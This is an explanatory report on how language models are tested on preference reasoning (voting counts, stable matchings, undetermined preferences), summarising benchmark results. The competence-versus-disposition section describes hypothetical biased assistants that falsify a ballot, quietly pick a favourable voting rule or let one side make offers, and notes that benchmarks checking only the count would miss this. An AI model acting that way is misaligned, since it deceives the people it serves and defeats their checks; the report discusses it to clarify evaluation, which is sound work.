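# Competence and disposition in preference-reasoning benchmarks: what the scores say about AI alignment

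## Rankings, voting rules and the two questions a test can ask

A preference-reasoning benchmark is a set of test problems about what people want. In each problem, a language model (the kind of AI system behind chat assistants) receives several people's rankings of some options and must work out something that follows from them, such as who wins a vote or how to pair people so that no two would both prefer each other to their assigned partners. An ordinary computer program can work out the right answer, so grading is mechanical.

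Researchers build these tests because people have begun to let language models act for them. In *Preference Reasoning under Indeterminacy in Large Language Models*, Hosseini, Khanna and Wang (2026) cite models that make decisions on a user's behalf and online platforms that use models to collect and combine the opinions of large groups. They tested four models from 2025 (GPT-5.2, Gemini 2.5 Pro, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and the open model OSS-120B) and call reasoning about preferences fundamental to alignment, the effort to make AI systems act on the intentions and values of the people they serve. That may well be right, but a model can correctly work out what a group of people wants and then do something else, and a test of its reasoning will not detect this.

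### Rankings, ties and gaps

The logic of preference starts from one relation, "at least as good as". In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Preferences* (2006), the other relations follow from it. If tea is at least as good as coffee for someone, and coffee is not at least as good as tea, she strictly prefers tea. If the relation holds both ways, she is indifferent. If it holds neither way, her preferences leave the two drinks unranked. A few terms come out of this:

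- A strict ranking gives every option its own place: A first, B second, C third.
- A tie puts two options in the same place: A first, then B and C level.
- A partial order ranks some pairs and leaves others open: A above B, A above C, nothing about B against C.
- Two options are incomparable when the stated preferences imply neither an order nor a tie between them, like B and C in the line above.
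- A preference profile is everybody's rankings taken together: Ann has A, B, C and Ben has C, B, A.

The benchmark problems also assume that preferences are transitive, meaning that anyone who ranks A above B and B above C also ranks A above C, even without having compared A with C. Real people sometimes break this rule, but most of the conclusions a model has to draw in these problems depend on it.

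Ties and gaps are easy to confuse. Suppose someone looking for a flat prefers a balcony to no balcony and a quiet street to a busy one, other things being equal. A flat with both is best for her and a flat with neither is worst, but these preferences don't settle whether she would rather have a balcony on a busy street or no balcony on a quiet one. *CP-nets* (Boutilier, Brafman and colleagues, 2011), a paper on how to represent preferences that hold other things being equal, makes the general point that separate judgments about two features don't settle the trade-off between them. If the two flats were tied, an agent could toss a coin to choose between them, but with a gap the coin might land on the flat she would hate.

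Gaps in a person's ranking also have different causes, and the Encyclopedia entry sorts them by whether anything could fill them. Sometimes a complete ranking exists, but she hasn't thought it through. Sometimes she could complete it in several ways, and nothing yet determines which. And sometimes she can't complete it at all, as when she has to say whether the death of a friend would be worse than the death of two acquaintances. An assistant could deal with the first kind of gap by asking a question, but it is much less clear that asking would help with the last.

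In real election data, options that a voter left unranked can easily turn into a tie. PrefLib, a public library of preference data, sorts rankings by whether they are complete and whether they allow ties. Its *Format Specification* includes ballots from the 2002 leadership vote of Debian, a free-software project. The file shown there records nine voters as ranking Bdale Garbee first and the three remaining options, one of them "None Of The Above", tied for last. Those voters had named only Garbee. The curators added the rest and label such files "imbued", meaning that somebody put in extra information, so the convention is harmless as long as the label is kept.

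### Four ways to count nine ballots

A voting rule is a procedure for choosing a winner from a profile of ballots. The standard rules are simple, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Voting Methods* describes them and many variants.

Under plurality, the option with the most first places wins. The Borda count gives points by position. With three options, a first place earns 2 points, a second 1 and a last 0. Instant-runoff, also known as the Hare rule or ranked-choice voting, proceeds in rounds. If no option has more than half of the first places, the option with the fewest is eliminated, and each ballot that had it on top passes to its next remaining option. The pairwise-majority winner, or Condorcet winner, is the option that beats every other in one-on-one votes. There may be no such option, so a rule built on it needs a fallback.

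Take nine voters and three options.

| Voters | First | Second | Third |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | A | B | C |
| 2 | B | C | A |
| 3 | C | B | A |

Plurality elects A, with 4 first places against 3 for C and 2 for B.

The Borda count elects B, with 11 points. A gets 2 points from each of four voters and nothing from the rest, for a total of 8. B gets 4 points from the first group, 4 from the second and 3 from the third. C gets 2 from the second group and 6 from the third, which also makes 8.

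B is also the Condorcet winner. It beats A 5 to 4 with the votes of the second and third groups, and it beats C 6 to 3 with the votes of the first and second groups.

Instant-runoff elects C. No candidate has the five first places needed for a majority, so B, with only two, is eliminated. Both ballots that ranked B first have C next, so C beats A by 5 to 4.

So the same nine ballots produce three different winners, and there is a case for each. More voters put A first than any other option, but five of the nine put A last, and A loses to either rival one-on-one. Nobody puts B last, though only two voters put B first.

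Plurality and Borda differ only in how many points they give a second place. If a first place earns 1 point, a second place s points and a last place nothing, A has 4 points, B has 2 + 7s and C has 3 + 2s. A wins if s is below 2/7, and B wins if it is above. Plurality sets s at 0 and Borda sets it at 1/2. The ballots don't determine how much a second place *should* be worth.

Borda and pairwise majority happen to agree here, but they don't always. In a 21-voter example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, one candidate wins every one-on-one contest, the closest by 11 to 10, while another wins the Borda count by 44 points to 38. Jean-Charles de Borda and the Marquis de Condorcet began arguing over such cases in the eighteenth century, and the dispute is still unsettled. *Aggregation*, a chapter of a Stanford textbook on learning from human preferences, calls the choice of rule "itself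 a value judgment".

People can make that judgment without noticing. Developers often tune language models on human choices between pairs of answers, and one common method is Direct Preference Optimization. According to the same chapter, a model trained this way ends up ranking answers as a Borda count would if two demanding conditions hold. The pairs must be an even sample of what the untuned model produces, and a standard statistical model of choice must fit the people who judge them. If the sampling is uneven, the implied voting rule changes. If the statistical model doesn't fit, the training may not correspond to any recognisable voting rule.

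Missing preferences make things worse. If the three C voters had listed only C, plurality and instant-runoff would give the same winners as before. But A would now beat B by 4 to 2, with three voters stating no preference between them, while B would still beat C by 6 to 3 and C would still beat A by 5 to 4. These majorities form a cycle, so there is no Condorcet winner. (Such cycles, known as the Condorcet paradox, can also arise from complete rankings.) The Borda result depends on how unlisted options are scored. If they get nothing, all three options finish on 8 points. If A and B split the remaining point on each of those three ballots, they tie on 9.5 and C stays at 8. A model that names a single Borda winner here has added preferences the voters didn't state, and the models of 2025 have serious difficulty with questions that have no determined answer.

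### Competence and disposition

Given complete ballots and a stated rule, each count above has a right answer that anyone can check by hand. A model that returns C as the Borda winner has made a mistake. Which rule to use and whether a model reports the winner it has found are separate questions.

Competence here means the ability to work out correctly what follows from given preferences and rules. Disposition means what a model tends to do when it could do otherwise, including whose preferences it acts on. The person or group it acts for is called the principal. Linguists use "competence" differently, to mean a speaker's knowledge of a language, which they contrast with performance, the speaker's actual use of it, including slips. In this report, a counting slip is a failure of competence, and competence is contrasted with disposition.

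An AI assistant can have competence, disposition, both or neither. Suppose the nine voters are members of a club whose rules prescribe instant-runoff, and they hand the ballots to an AI assistant. The members are the assistant's principal, and it should announce C as the winner.

| | Inclined to serve the members | Not inclined to serve the members |
|---|---|---|
| Able to work out the result | Drops B, passes two ballots to C, announces C. | Biased towards A. Finds that A trails C by one vote in the last round, swaps A and C on one of the two B-first ballots, announces A. |
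| Unable to work out the result | Stops after the first places, mistakes the leader for the winner, announces A. | Biased towards A. Treats B as the main rival and moves B to last place on the four A-first ballots. The club's counting program still returns C, and the assistant announces C. |

The tampering in the lower right corner fails because instant-runoff doesn't count a ballot's lower choices until its first choice is eliminated. The tampering above it works because changing one ballot turns a 5–4 result for C into a 5–4 result for A.

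Two of the four assistants announce C and two announce A. A club secretary who sees only the announcement can't tell the honest bungler from the skilled cheat, and may well thank the clumsy cheat. Better counting helps the members when the assistant is in the left column, but hurts them when it is in the right column, because it turns a failed fraud into a successful one.

The skilled cheat can also be subtler. Suppose the club's rules don't name a voting method, and the assistant, still biased towards A, proposes plurality. It then counts correctly and announces A. This assistant would get full marks on a benchmark that states the rule and checks the count, because its bias affected the choice of rule and not the counting.

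Researchers who study AI systems more generally draw a similar distinction between capabilities and propensities, which *A Battery for AI Propensity Measurement* (2026) informally describes as what a system can do and what it tends to do. Competence as defined above is one narrow capability. *Capabilities Ain't All You Need* (Romero-Alvarado, Martínez-Plumed et al., 2026) gives a hypothetical case that belongs in the upper right corner of the table. A system is very good at assigning staff to tasks to maximise output, but it has a gender or age bias. It can find the best assignment when those factors are absent, but it produces unfair or wasteful assignments when they are present, and more skill at assignment would not fix this.

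They also show why the two need different measuring instruments. For a capability, the usual statistical model makes the chance of success on a test item rise steadily with ability:

P(success) = σ(a(θ − b)), where σ(x) = 1/(1 + e^(−x)).

Here θ is the system's ability, b the difficulty of the item and a the steepness of the curve. More ability is never worse. For a propensity such as appetite for risk, both too much and too little can spoil the result, so Romero-Alvarado and colleagues multiply two such curves:

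P(success) ∝ σ(a(θ − l)) · σ(a(u − θ)).

Now θ is the strength of the tendency, and l and u are the lower and upper edges of the band in which it does no harm. The product is rescaled so that it peaks at 1 in the middle of the band. As u goes to infinity, the second factor approaches 1, leaving the ordinary capability curve.

The width of the band depends on the item. In their example, a system that likes the colour red has to pick the fuller of two pots. If the red pot holds $100 and the blue one $101, even a very slight preference for red makes it choose wrongly. If the blue pot holds $200 instead, the system still chooses correctly with a much stronger preference. A bias can therefore go unnoticed through a long test if none of the items has options that are close in value.

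The clause "when it could do otherwise" in the definition of disposition also matters in practice. If a model can't carry out an instant-runoff count, we learn next to nothing about what it favours when it answers A. Romero-Alvarado and colleagues therefore wrote deliberately easy questions for measuring propensities, so that a wrong answer would more likely reflect a leaning than a lack of skill. Preference-reasoning benchmarks mostly use hard problems instead, and give the model no obvious reason to favour one answer over another. That is a sensible way to measure competence, but we can learn little else from it.

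### Khanna's version of the divide

Samarth Khanna of Pennsylvania State University, who helps build these benchmarks and co-authored the study of the four models, makes this distinction himself. In *Ethical Decision-making with AI*, a two-page research statement for the AAAI conference on artificial intelligence, Khanna (2026) separates "normative alignment" from "procedural competence". Normative alignment means that a model captures the fairness norms and moral intuitions that society endorses, while procedural competence is the ability to apply transparent, principled rules for combining people's preferences.

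He thinks trust needs both, and that a failure in either one undermines trust, accountability and fairness. He argues that even when a model's values are right, the outcome still depends on applying the procedure faithfully. The honest bungler in the club is an example. The biased staff planner illustrates the other half of the argument, since its procedure works well but serves the wrong end.

Khanna's research gives an example of an apparent inclination without the matching ability. He and Hadi Hosseini asked language models to divide goods among people, given how much each person valued them. The models rarely produced equitable divisions, which leave everyone equally well off by their own valuation, although human subjects often prioritise these. The models also struggled when explicitly asked for an equitable division, but they chose equitable divisions disproportionately often when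 offered ready-made options. Khanna concludes that the difficulty lies at least partly in the computation, so the models' failure to produce equitable divisions need not mean they care little about equality. That seems the natural reading, though a choice from a short menu is only one kind of evidence about what a model favours.

His two terms don't correspond exactly to disposition and competence. Normative alignment compares a model's judgments with those of people in general, while disposition also covers whose interests the model serves. An assistant that negotiates a price for a buyer should pursue the buyer's interests, within limits, and perfect agreement with public opinion about fair prices would not show that it does. Khanna partly addresses this with a third requirement, personalization, under which a model should capture how individuals differ as well as what the majority thinks,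 but a model could describe one person's values accurately and still act on someone else's.

The word "faithfully" is also somewhat ambiguous. Applying a rule faithfully can mean counting correctly, which is competence, or reporting the actual result, which is disposition. Khanna includes both under procedure. He also counts a failure in either of his dimensions as misalignment, so a miscalculated Borda count would be an alignment failure. Not everyone in the field would accept that usage.

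## Tests with complete rankings: retrieval, comparison, matching and voting

Tests of competence are easy to produce when everyone has ranked every option without ties and the question names the rule to apply. A program generates random rankings and writes them into a question, an exact algorithm computes the correct answer, and a checker scores the language model's answer. Researchers can create as many new problems as they like and make them harder by adding people.

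A common way to draw the rankings, called impartial culture, makes all orderings equally likely and each person's ranking independent of the others. Real people's rankings agree much more than these do, so a score on such problems is only a rough guide to performance on problems with real rankings.

If the question is who comes fourth on someone's list, the checker can compare the response with the right name. But many matching problems have several right answers, so the checker has to test whether the response has the required property.

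### Pairing three apprentices

Much of this research uses matching problems. In the simplest kind, each member of two equal-sized groups ranks everyone in the other group, and the task is to pair them off. For example, three apprentices might be looking for places with three tradespeople, who can take one each.

| | First | Second | Third |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dana | baker | mechanic | printer |
| Eli | baker | mechanic | printer |
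| Fay | mechanic | baker | printer |
| Baker | Fay | Eli | Dana |
| Mechanic | Eli | Fay | Dana |
| Printer | Dana | Eli | Fay |

Suppose a matching assigns Dana to the baker, Eli to the mechanic and Fay to the printer. Eli would rather work for the baker, and the baker would rather have Eli than Dana. Eli and the baker are a blocking pair because they prefer each other to their assigned partners. Fay and the baker also block this matching. More generally, if μ(x) is the partner that a matching μ gives to x, then a and b block μ when a ranks b above μ(a) and b ranks a above μ(b). A matching with no blocking pair is stable. Stability matters in practice because a blocking pair has good reason to ignore the matching and make a private arrangement.

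In 1962 David Gale and Lloyd Shapley published a procedure, deferred acceptance, that always finds a stable matching. One side applies, and the other side holds on to the best application so far without committing to it. If the apprentices apply, it runs like this:

1. Dana applies to the baker, who has nobody yet and holds her application.
2. Eli applies to the baker, who prefers him to Dana and lets her go.
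3. Dana applies to her second choice, the mechanic, who has nobody yet and holds her application.
4. Fay applies to the mechanic, who prefers her to Dana and lets Dana go.
5. Dana applies to the printer, who has nobody yet. Everyone now has a place, and the provisional places become final.

Eli ends up with the baker, Fay with the mechanic and Dana with the printer. No pair can block this result. If an apprentice would rather be with a different tradesperson, she must already have applied to that tradesperson and lost out to someone they preferred. Tradespeople only swap an apprentice for one they prefer, so that tradesperson still has someone they prefer to her.

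One other of the six possible matchings is stable. It pairs Fay with the baker, Eli with the mechanic and Dana with the printer, and deferred acceptance produces it if the tradespeople make the offers. In general, the side that makes the offers gets the best partners it could have in any stable matching, and the other side gets the worst.

### From single lookups to whole matchings

The main study of this kind is *Matching Markets Meet LLMs* (Hosseini, Khanna and Singh, 2025). It uses 300 preference profiles, 100 each with 10, 20 and 50 people on each side. In half of the profiles, every ranking is drawn uniformly at random ("impartial culture"). In the other half, everyone on one side has the same ranking of the other side, a "master list". Such a profile has only one stable matching, which can be found simply by going down the master list and giving each person their favourite among those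 still free.

From these profiles they made 2,850 questions:

- 900 are about the rankings themselves. Some ask who is in a given place on somebody's list, and others ask which of two people she prefers. The hardest ask whether someone with a given partner would accept a particular new proposal, which is one step of deferred acceptance.
- 300 ask for a stable matching.
- 1,050 present a matching and ask whether it is stable.
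- The remaining 600 present an unstable matching and ask the model to repair it.

The seven models date from late 2024 and early 2025. Two are ordinary chat models, and five are reasoning models, trained to work through a problem at length before answering. Gemini 2.5 Pro, the best of them, answered 99.67% of the questions about rankings correctly but produced stable matchings in only 68.33% of cases. Its success rate on matchings fell steeply as the problems got larger. The table shows the percentage of stable matchings, with each figure based on 50 problems.

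| Model | Random, 10 a side | Random, 20 | Random, 50 | Master list, 10 | Master list, 20 | Master list, 50 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.3-70B | 2 | 0 | 0 | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 6 | 0 | 0 | 8 | 0 | 0 |
| DeepSeek-70B | 70 | 0 | 0 | 72 | 14 | 0 |
| QwQ-32B | 76 | 14 | 0 | 90 | 34 | 0 |
| o3-mini | 100 | 68 | 0 | 96 | 80 | 0 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 100 | 42 | 0 | 98 | 86 | 54 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 98 | 90 | 8 | 98 | 88 | 40 |

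(Gemini 2.5 Pro's six numbers average 70.3%, slightly above the published overall figure. The mismatch is too small to matter here.)

In the largest random markets, Gemini 2.5 Pro found a stable matching in four of fifty attempts, and the other six models found none. All the models identified the right algorithm, deferred acceptance, in their responses, although the prompt didn't name it. Spelling out its steps in the prompt made a statistically significant difference in only one comparison, and worked examples didn't help the four weaker models. Further training on the task (fine-tuning) helped only in the smaller markets.

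Matchings can also fail to different degrees, so Hosseini and colleagues measured the share of people who belong to at least one blocking pair. This instability rate averaged 7% for Gemini 2.5 Pro and 54% for Llama-3.3-70B. Even the weak models did better than random pairing, so they used the rankings to some extent.

The questions about whether a matching is stable show how misleading an accuracy figure can be. The two chat models were right about 80% of the time when the matching was unstable and about 20% of the time when it was stable. They answered "unstable" about 80% of the time in both cases, often based on blocking pairs that didn't exist. Their overall accuracy was 57% and 58%. Judging by the question counts, 600 of the 1,050 matchings were unstable, so a program that always answered "unstable" would also have scored 57%.

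The reasoning models had a different weakness. They were good at recognising random pairings as unstable but significantly worse when the matching had one blocking pair or none. This fits the amount of searching required. With 50 people a side, a random pairing leaves about 95% of them in some blocking pair, so one is easy to find. A lone blocking pair is one of 2,450 couples the model has to check.

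Repairing a matching was no easier than making one. For half of these problems, the researchers took a stable matching and swapped two people's partners to create exactly one blocking pair, so swapping them back would have been enough. In the largest markets, Gemini 2.5 Pro returned a stable matching for 2% of the random profiles and 16% of the master-list ones. In the matchings it was given, 2% of people were in a blocking pair, compared with an average of 21% in those it returned.

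### How errors build up

Hosseini and colleagues attribute the gap between reading rankings and producing matchings to the length of the task, since even a model that rarely makes mistakes will make one if it has to take enough steps.

With random rankings, each application goes in effect to a random member of the other side, and the procedure stops when the last of them receives one. While k of the 50 are still waiting, it takes about 50/k applications to reach one of them. The expected total is therefore roughly

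50 × (1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/50) ≈ 225.

(This is slightly too high, because nobody applies to the same person twice.) If the chance of getting each step right is 99.67% and the steps are independent, the chance of getting all 225 right is 0.9967^225, or about 48%. This is only an illustration, since nobody has measured Gemini 2.5 Pro's error rate per step in a real run. Its actual result was much worse, at 8%.

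Part of the difference may come from the 99.67% figure, which pools markets of all sizes and amounts to three wrong answers on 900 questions. The better models made errors especially in the larger profiles. If all three errors were among the roughly 300 questions about the largest markets, accuracy there was 99%, and 0.99^225 is about 10%. The compounding explanation could therefore be nearly right, but three errors are too few to tell.

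I doubt that misread rankings are the whole explanation, though, and a comparison between two other models points the same way.

 

QwQ-32B and DeepSeek-R1 answered almost the same share of ranking questions correctly, 96.9% and 96.2%, yet QwQ-32B produced stable matchings in 36% of cases and DeepSeek-R1 in 64%. Bookkeeping is one possible explanation for the gap. A question about a single proposal states the receiver's current partner, whereas in a full run the model must track up to fifty provisional pairs as they change. Hosseini and colleagues suggest testing the procedure one step at a time to find where mistakes occur.

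Some mistakes are also harmless. If someone running the apprentice market misreads the mechanic's list in step 4 and keeps Dana, then Fay applies to the baker and displaces Eli, Eli applies to the mechanic and displaces Dana, and Dana goes to the printer. The result is the other stable matching. The illustration is therefore too pessimistic in this respect, which makes the observed 8% harder to explain by misreading alone.

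Results from 2026 are consistent with this. In the study of GPT-5.2 and three other models, Hosseini and colleagues found essentially no errors on answerable retrieval and comparison questions up to size 100, but failures began at 200. When the models had to construct whole outcomes from complete rankings, accuracy still fell quickly as the market grew. This happened both for stability and for other targets, such as Pareto optimality (nobody can do better without somebody else doing worse) and the highest total satisfaction.

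In *From Preference to Reciprocity*, Fan, Nie and colleagues (2026) simulated a marriage market with 50 men and 50 women and gave a language model everyone's complete rankings. Over 50 runs, its matchings had an average of 9.4 blocking pairs, with a standard deviation of 10.7. The main results identify this solver only by its role, not by model, so the figure can't be compared directly with any score above. Deferred acceptance needed about 873 proposals in this market, nearly four times the estimate for random rankings. At 99.67% accuracy per step, a run of that length would succeed about 6% of the time.

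These results are for models working without tools. When Hosseini and colleagues let models write and run code, the size-related errors on answerable questions about rankings disappeared. Deferred acceptance takes only a couple of dozen lines of code, so an assistant that can run programs may be far more competent at matching with complete rankings than the models were in these tests.

### College places

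A college can take more than one student, which adds a constraint that a model can break. *Reasoning with Preference Constraints* (Fauchard, Carvalho and colleagues, 2025) tested six open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download, on 369 college-admission problems with 5 to 20 students. In some problems the students rank every college. In others they rank only some, but the unlisted colleges count as unacceptable, so every problem has a definite answer. Scores varied a lot with the number of students but little with the type of list.

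An answer is feasible if no student has two places and no college exceeds its capacity. It is stable if, in addition, no student prefers a college that either has a free seat or would rather have her than somebody it admitted. And it is student-optimal if no student does better in any other stable matching. Fauchard and colleagues also checked for blocking pairs in answers that broke the capacity limits. With the plainest prompt, the percentages of usable answers that passed were:

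| Model | Feasible | No blocking pair, capacity ignored | Stable | Student-optimal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-oss 120B | 98.4 | 81.2 | 80.6 | 79.2 |
| Llama 70B | 35.5 | 14.6 | 2.4 | 1.4 |
| Mistral 7B | 14.6 | 47.9 | 3.0 | 3.0 |

GPT-oss, the open model that also appears in the 2026 study, almost always respected the capacities, and about four in five of its answers were stable. The gap is unsurprising, because stability requires comparing each student's place with every college she likes better, while respecting capacities only requires counting the students at each college.

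Fauchard and colleagues read Mistral's 47.9% as a sign that this small model grasps stability better than its other scores suggest. That seems too generous, because a model that ignores capacity can assign all students to their first choices, which leaves no blocking pairs because no student wants to move. This shortcut scores well on the measure, just as always answering "unstable" scores well on a set of unstable matchings.

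The researchers also told models what was wrong with an answer and let them try again, up to five times. On problems with 5 or 10 students, this raised the share of stable matchings from the reasoning model QwQ-32B from 87% to 99%. But answers didn't improve steadily from one attempt to the next, and for some models the last attempt was worse than an earlier one. The researchers suspect that much of the gain came from having several tries.

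### Counting votes and knowing about votes

Small errors usually matter less in a vote count than in a matching. If the winner of a plurality vote leads by fifty ballots, a few miscounted ballots won't change the result, whereas a single misplaced couple can make a large matching unstable. In a close vote, such as the 5–4 instant-runoff count in the nine-ballot example, one miscounted ballot can change the winner.

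Researchers seem to have tested plain vote counting less than matching. The closest benchmark from 2026 is probably *Do Large Language Model Voters Strategize?*, which uses generated profiles, stated voting rules and tie-breaking orders, and an exact algorithm as its "oracle". But its subject is tactical voting, so working out the winner is only part of the task.

Peters (2026), in *Social Choice Quiz Results*, instead tested knowledge of social choice theory. The quiz has 25 multiple-choice questions, mostly about which formal properties various rules for voting, dividing goods and allotting seats satisfy. One question is whether the Borda count respects majorities, meaning that an option with more than half of the first places always wins. It does with two candidates but may not with three. If three voters rank A, B, C and two rank B, C, A, then A has a majority of first places, but B wins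 by 7 points to 6. Claude Sonnet 4.6 answered "No" without qualification and got no credit.

Gemini 3.1 Pro, the best model in the quiz, scored 20 out of 25. GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored 12 each, and the older o3 scored 8. Most questions allow several correct options, and an answer earned a point only if it included exactly the correct ones. Peters put all 25 questions into one prompt, so the quiz partly tests whether a model can stay accurate over many questions, as he notes. With so few questions, small differences between models mean little.

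One question, which goes beyond recall, asks how many times, at worst, you have to ask a voter for their favourite among a set of options to run an instant-runoff election with n voters and m options. Ten of the eleven runs gave an answer proportional to n × m, as if every voter had to answer again in every round. But only voters whose favourite has just dropped out need to answer again. With k options left, the one with the fewest first places has at most n/k of them, and summing over the rounds gives a total proportional to n log m. The one correct answer came from Gemini 3 Flash, which got the question wrong in a second run.

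Knowing the properties of voting rules and counting ballots correctly are different abilities. A model could recite the properties of instant-runoff voting and still lose track of a transferred ballot, or count perfectly without knowing any theory. Theory would matter more than accurate counting to a club that wants advice on which rule to adopt.

### The goal comes with the question

A model that passes these tests can take a set of rankings and a stated target and find an outcome that meets the target, at least for problems of the size and kind tested. An assistant needs this ability to run a matching or an election without outside help. The 2025 models' failures in large markets are good reason not to rely on them there without a program to check their results.

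But the question already specifies the goal. In the matching-market study, the standard prompt asks for the stable matching that is best for the side that proposes. That is a substantial choice to make on people's behalf. In the marriage market that Fan and colleagues simulated, deferred acceptance with men proposing gave men, on average, their 16.7th choice and women their 19.5th. Requiring stability is also a choice. When the simulated people searched for partners themselves, using what they had learned from earlier rejections, the matchings had about 16 blocking pairs on average, but their combined satisfaction score was 56.0, compared with 54.9 for the stable matchings.

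An assistant biased towards employers could let them make the offers, much as the club's assistant proposed plurality, and a checker that looks only for blocking pairs wouldn't detect this. Fauchard and colleagues' student-optimality criterion would detect the equivalent trick in college admissions, because they specify in their question that the students' interests come first.

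## Partial preferences and questions without an answer

All the matching and voting problems above have at least one right answer. Outside a test, people seldom rank every option, and they sometimes ask for an impossible outcome.

A question about preferences can lack an answer in two ways. The stated preferences may not settle it. For example, someone who has said only that she prefers pizza to sushi has told us nothing about ramen. Or the preferences may be complete, but no outcome meets the requested condition, as when two people both insist on the same room. Hosseini and colleagues call these epistemic and structural indeterminacy in their 2026 study of four models. An assistant can ask for a missing preference. If no outcome can meet the condition, more questions about preferences won't help, and the assistant should say that the request is impossible.

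The test pairs questions that the rankings answer ("determined") with questions that they don't ("undetermined"), drawn from the same rankings, so the length of the lists or the notation can't explain a gap in scores. It has 1,740 distinct questions about what preferences imply and another 3,660 prompts that ask for whole outcomes. In the baseline, the four models answered in a single attempt without tools. Most scores rest on about 30 responses, which is enough to tell 0% from 100% but not much more. A score of 20% on 30 questions is compatible with a true rate from about 10% to 37%.

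When the preferences didn't settle a question, an answer counted as right only if it said so. Hosseini and colleagues found that the programs that checked whole outcomes agreed with a brute-force solver on all 1,800 small random problems they tested.

### Chains of stated preferences

Suppose someone prefers a to b, b to c, and d to c. She must also prefer a to c, because the first two statements form a chain from a down to c. No chain connects a and d, so her preference between them is undetermined. Three complete rankings fit her statements: d, a, b, c; a, d, b, c; and a, b, d, c. All three put a above c, but only two put a above d. That majority is not evidence that she prefers a to d, because it only counts possible rankings.

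Hosseini and colleagues gave the models 50, 80 or 150 such statements about 100 items and asked which of two items the person preferred. The table shows the percentage of correct answers with 50 and with 150 statements. Where a chain existed, it had length nine.

| Model | Chain exists, 50 statements | Chain exists, 150 | No chain, 50 | No chain, 150 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 100 | 100 | 80 | 50 |
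| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 100 | 100 | 13 | 0 |
| OSS-120B | 100 | 23 | 100 | 100 |
| GPT-5.2 | 100 | 17 | 100 | 97 |

Claude almost always named a winner, even when there was none. Most often it compared how many items each option was above or below. In the small example, this would favour a (above b and c) over d (above c only). Gemini sometimes did the same and sometimes treated the question as containing a typing error by the user, then filled in the missing chain.

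GPT-5.2 and OSS-120B made the opposite mistake of stopping the search too early and declaring the items incomparable. This is probably because more statements create many more paths to check. With 50 statements among 100 items, each item is directly above 0.5 other items on average, so the paths down from it soon end. With 150 statements, the average is 1.5, and the number of paths grows at each step. Both models always found chains of length three, even among 150 statements.

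GPT-5.2 and OSS-120B would therefore have come out far ahead on a test with only undetermined questions. If the two kinds of question count equally, the scores with 150 statements are 75% for Gemini, 62% for OSS-120B, 57% for GPT-5.2 and 50% for Claude, which is also what a program that always replied "can't tell" would get.

### Pizza and tacos, or sushi and ramen

The clearest failures came from questions about bundles. Suppose someone ranks four dishes in the order pizza, sushi, ramen, tacos, and the question is whether she would rather have pizza and ramen or sushi and tacos. The first bundle is better item by item, because she ranks pizza above sushi and ramen above tacos.

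Her ranking doesn't determine whether she prefers pizza and tacos to sushi and ramen. She ranks pizza above both sushi and ramen but tacos below both, so matching the dishes one to one doesn't show that either bundle is better. Her ranking fits values of 10, 9, 8 and 1, from favorite to least favorite, which give pizza and tacos a total of 11 and sushi and ramen 17. It also fits values of 10, 4, 3 and 2, which give totals of 12 and 7.

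This gap is like the one between a balcony and a quiet street. Boutilier and colleagues point out that numerical weights would close such gaps, provided each feature contributes to the total independently. Even the "determined" bundle question needs some independence of this sort. In one of their examples, someone prefers white wine with fish soup but red wine with vegetable soup, so no single ranking of wines fits her preferences. If our diner can't stand pizza and ramen in the same meal, the item-by-item answer is wrong. Hosseini and colleagues adopt the standard assumption that items don't interact in this way, but their question templates don't state it, so which questions count as determined is partly a convention of the field.

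Still, the results are lopsided enough to hold up despite this minor objection. The researchers tested four models on three types of ranking (complete, cut short, and with ties), for twelve combinations in all. On determined bundle questions, the models scored 100% in eleven combinations and 85% in the other. On undetermined ones, the best score was 20%, and seven of the twelve were zero. In at least 80% of cases in every combination, the model went by the best item in each bundle and ignored the rest. By that rule, the bundle of pizza and tacos wins because it contains pizza. Claude occasionally added up the ranks instead, which would give a tie at 5 in this example.

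The models used the best-item rule even where it looks least sensible. Given a choice between one highly ranked item and a bundle of lower-ranked ones, in some cases more than twenty, all four picked the single item every time. The notation did not cause this behaviour. When the problem was instead an ordinary English description of a person choosing a meal, GPT-5.2 recognised none of 60 undetermined comparisons and OSS-120B recognised about one.

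Marking down a model that guesses and says so would be unfair, so Hosseini and colleagues rescored the answers, giving credit to any that named the best-item rule as an assumption. Gemini's score rose from 10% to 23%, Claude's from 3% to 20% and GPT-5.2's from 17% to 20%, while OSS-120B's stayed at zero. Between 70% and 100% of the answers applied the rule without mentioning it.

Models invented more preferences when a person's list was incomplete. When asked to rank four items, two of which weren't on the person's list, GPT-5.2, Claude and OSS-120B ranked all four every time. Gemini sometimes added the missing items to the end of a short list in alphabetical order.

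When asked how many people prefer one item to another, models often counted everyone who had listed the first item but not the second. The marking treats this as an unwarranted assumption, which seems a little harsh. The college-admission problems treated unlisted options as unacceptable, and Hosseini and colleagues follow the same convention when they ask for complete outcomes from partial lists. If a model learned the convention from such problems, applying it here is partly excusable, but the answer should state the assumption.

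### Requests that no outcome can meet

Complete rankings can also leave a question without an answer when they contain ties. For example, suppose Ann, Ben and Cem each own a flat and want to swap. Ann and Cem each rank Ben's flat first, their own second and the other's last. Ben likes Ann's and Cem's flats equally and prefers either to his own.

An allocation is in the *strict core* if no group could do better by trading its members' original flats among themselves, where "better" means that at least one member gains and none loses. Here every allocation fails:

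- If Ann and Ben swap, Ben and Cem object. Cem would gain by trading with Ben, and Ben would be just as happy.
- If Ben and Cem swap, Ann and Ben object for the same reason.
- If nobody moves, Ann and Ben would both gain by swapping.
- In the three remaining allocations, Ann or Cem ends up in the other's flat and would rather have stayed at home.

The weak core, which allows an objection only when every member of the group gains, contains both of the simple swaps.

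Ties also create three grades of stability. A matching is *weakly stable*, the ordinary sense of stability, if no two people would both gain by pairing up. It is *strongly stable* if no two people could pair up so that one gains and the other doesn't lose. It is *super stable* if no two people could pair up without at least one of them losing.

Suppose the baker and the mechanic both prefer Dana to Eli, and Dana likes both jobs equally. Whichever of them gets Eli would rather have Dana, and Dana would be no worse off switching, so no matching is strongly stable. If all four people are indifferent, both possible matchings are strongly stable but neither is super stable.

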